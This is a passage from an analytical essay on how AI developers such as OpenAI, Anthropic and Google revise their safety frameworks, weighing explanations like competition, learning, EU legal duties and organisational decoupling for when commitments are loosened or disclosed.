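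OpenAI therefore applied the threshold twice without first rewriting it. This counts against the idea that developers always loosen a commitment before it can constrain them. It is weaker evidence that keeping the threshold was a burden, because OpenAI might have restricted a hacking tool anyway. The forthcoming rewrite could still loosen the threshold.

A comparison based on unchanged commitments can leave out promises that a developer removed long before they would bind. Anthropic removed its promises about higher thresholds in February 2026, so a study of only the commitments in force when it reached its automated-research threshold in November would have missed them. Researchers should therefore follow each commitment from its adoption and record whether the developer loosened it before or after reaching the threshold. They would also need to keep applying the threshold's original definition,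 because Anthropic later changed it.

### Persuasion: one company drops a risk and another adds it

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. In September Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. These opposite decisions about similar risks, made just over five months apart, are the closest thing in the record to a matched comparison.

The claim explains these two cases poorly. OpenAI dropped a limit that was far from constraining it, which does not fit the idea that developers loosen commitments that bind. Google's new threshold may have required little of Google, but there is too little evidence to count that case for or against the claim.

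Competition does not explain the cases any better. Google added a limit shortly after one of its main rivals dropped a similar one, although a limit with a distant threshold would have put Google at little disadvantage.

Learning is compatible with both decisions but doesn't explain why they differ. OpenAI applied its new criteria for tracked risks and decided to handle persuasion elsewhere. Google drew on its own research into manipulation. Its threshold, as Flynn and colleagues define it, covers changes in belief that build up over a user's interactions with a model, but only if they would lead to severe harm. Google thus fitted a gradual social risk into a framework about severe harm. OpenAI could have done something similar by raising its old threshold, so its criteria alone did not require it to drop persuasion from its tracked risks.

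Legal duty explains the timing better. The EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025, between the two revisions, and lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. Google signed the Code and added its manipulation threshold within months. OpenAI also signed, but later described its legal duties in a separate document, so signing did not require a company to put manipulation back in its main framework. If the law was the main reason for Google's addition, other signatories should also have added manipulation to their main frameworks or other documents after July 2025, and Meta, which refused to sign, should have been less likely to do so.

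The two cases are far from a perfect match, because OpenAI was giving up an existing category that it tested for, whereas Google was creating a new one. Running the same persuasion tests on both companies' 2025 models would show how far each company's models were from its own threshold and from the other's. Even then, two companies are only enough to suggest an explanation, which other researchers could test on more cases.

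### Quiet changes and costly changes

Zhu considers two theories from organisation studies, both about how visible a change is to outsiders rather than how much the developer gains or loses from it.

The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, each group sees its own part of the work and nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. If the same happens with frameworks, the people who write a changelog would describe the themes they had in mind and overlook many individual edits. Zhu thinks this fits the one-third of changes that developers describe only in general terms in their accounts. But it doesn't explain why developers would disclose loosenings less openly than strengthenings.

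John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described decoupling, in which organisations display one set of formal rules to outsiders while their work follows another. Such an organisation would publicise the safeguards it adds and say less about the ones it weakens. Zhu finds that this theory fits AI developers' greater silence about the commitments they loosen, but does not infer that anyone intended to hide the changes.

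The evidence for decoupling is fairly weak. The gap in disclosure between loosenings and strengthenings disappears if partial announcements count as disclosure, and Zhu's coders agreed least on whether an announcement was full or partial. Zhu also compares frameworks with changelogs, whereas decoupling is mainly a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does, so a full test would require evidence of the developers' practice.

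A developer can silently loosen a commitment that wasn't constraining it. Zhu classifies Anthropic's October 2024 softening of its pause promise as silent, although the promise was not yet constraining the company. When Anthropic dropped its remaining promises to pause in February 2026, they were closer to binding, and it explained the decision at length. If developers hide the loosenings that benefit them most, binding commitments should make up a larger share of silent loosenings than of announced ones. To test this, a researcher would only need to add bindingness scores to Zhu's coding sheet, which already records which changes were silent.
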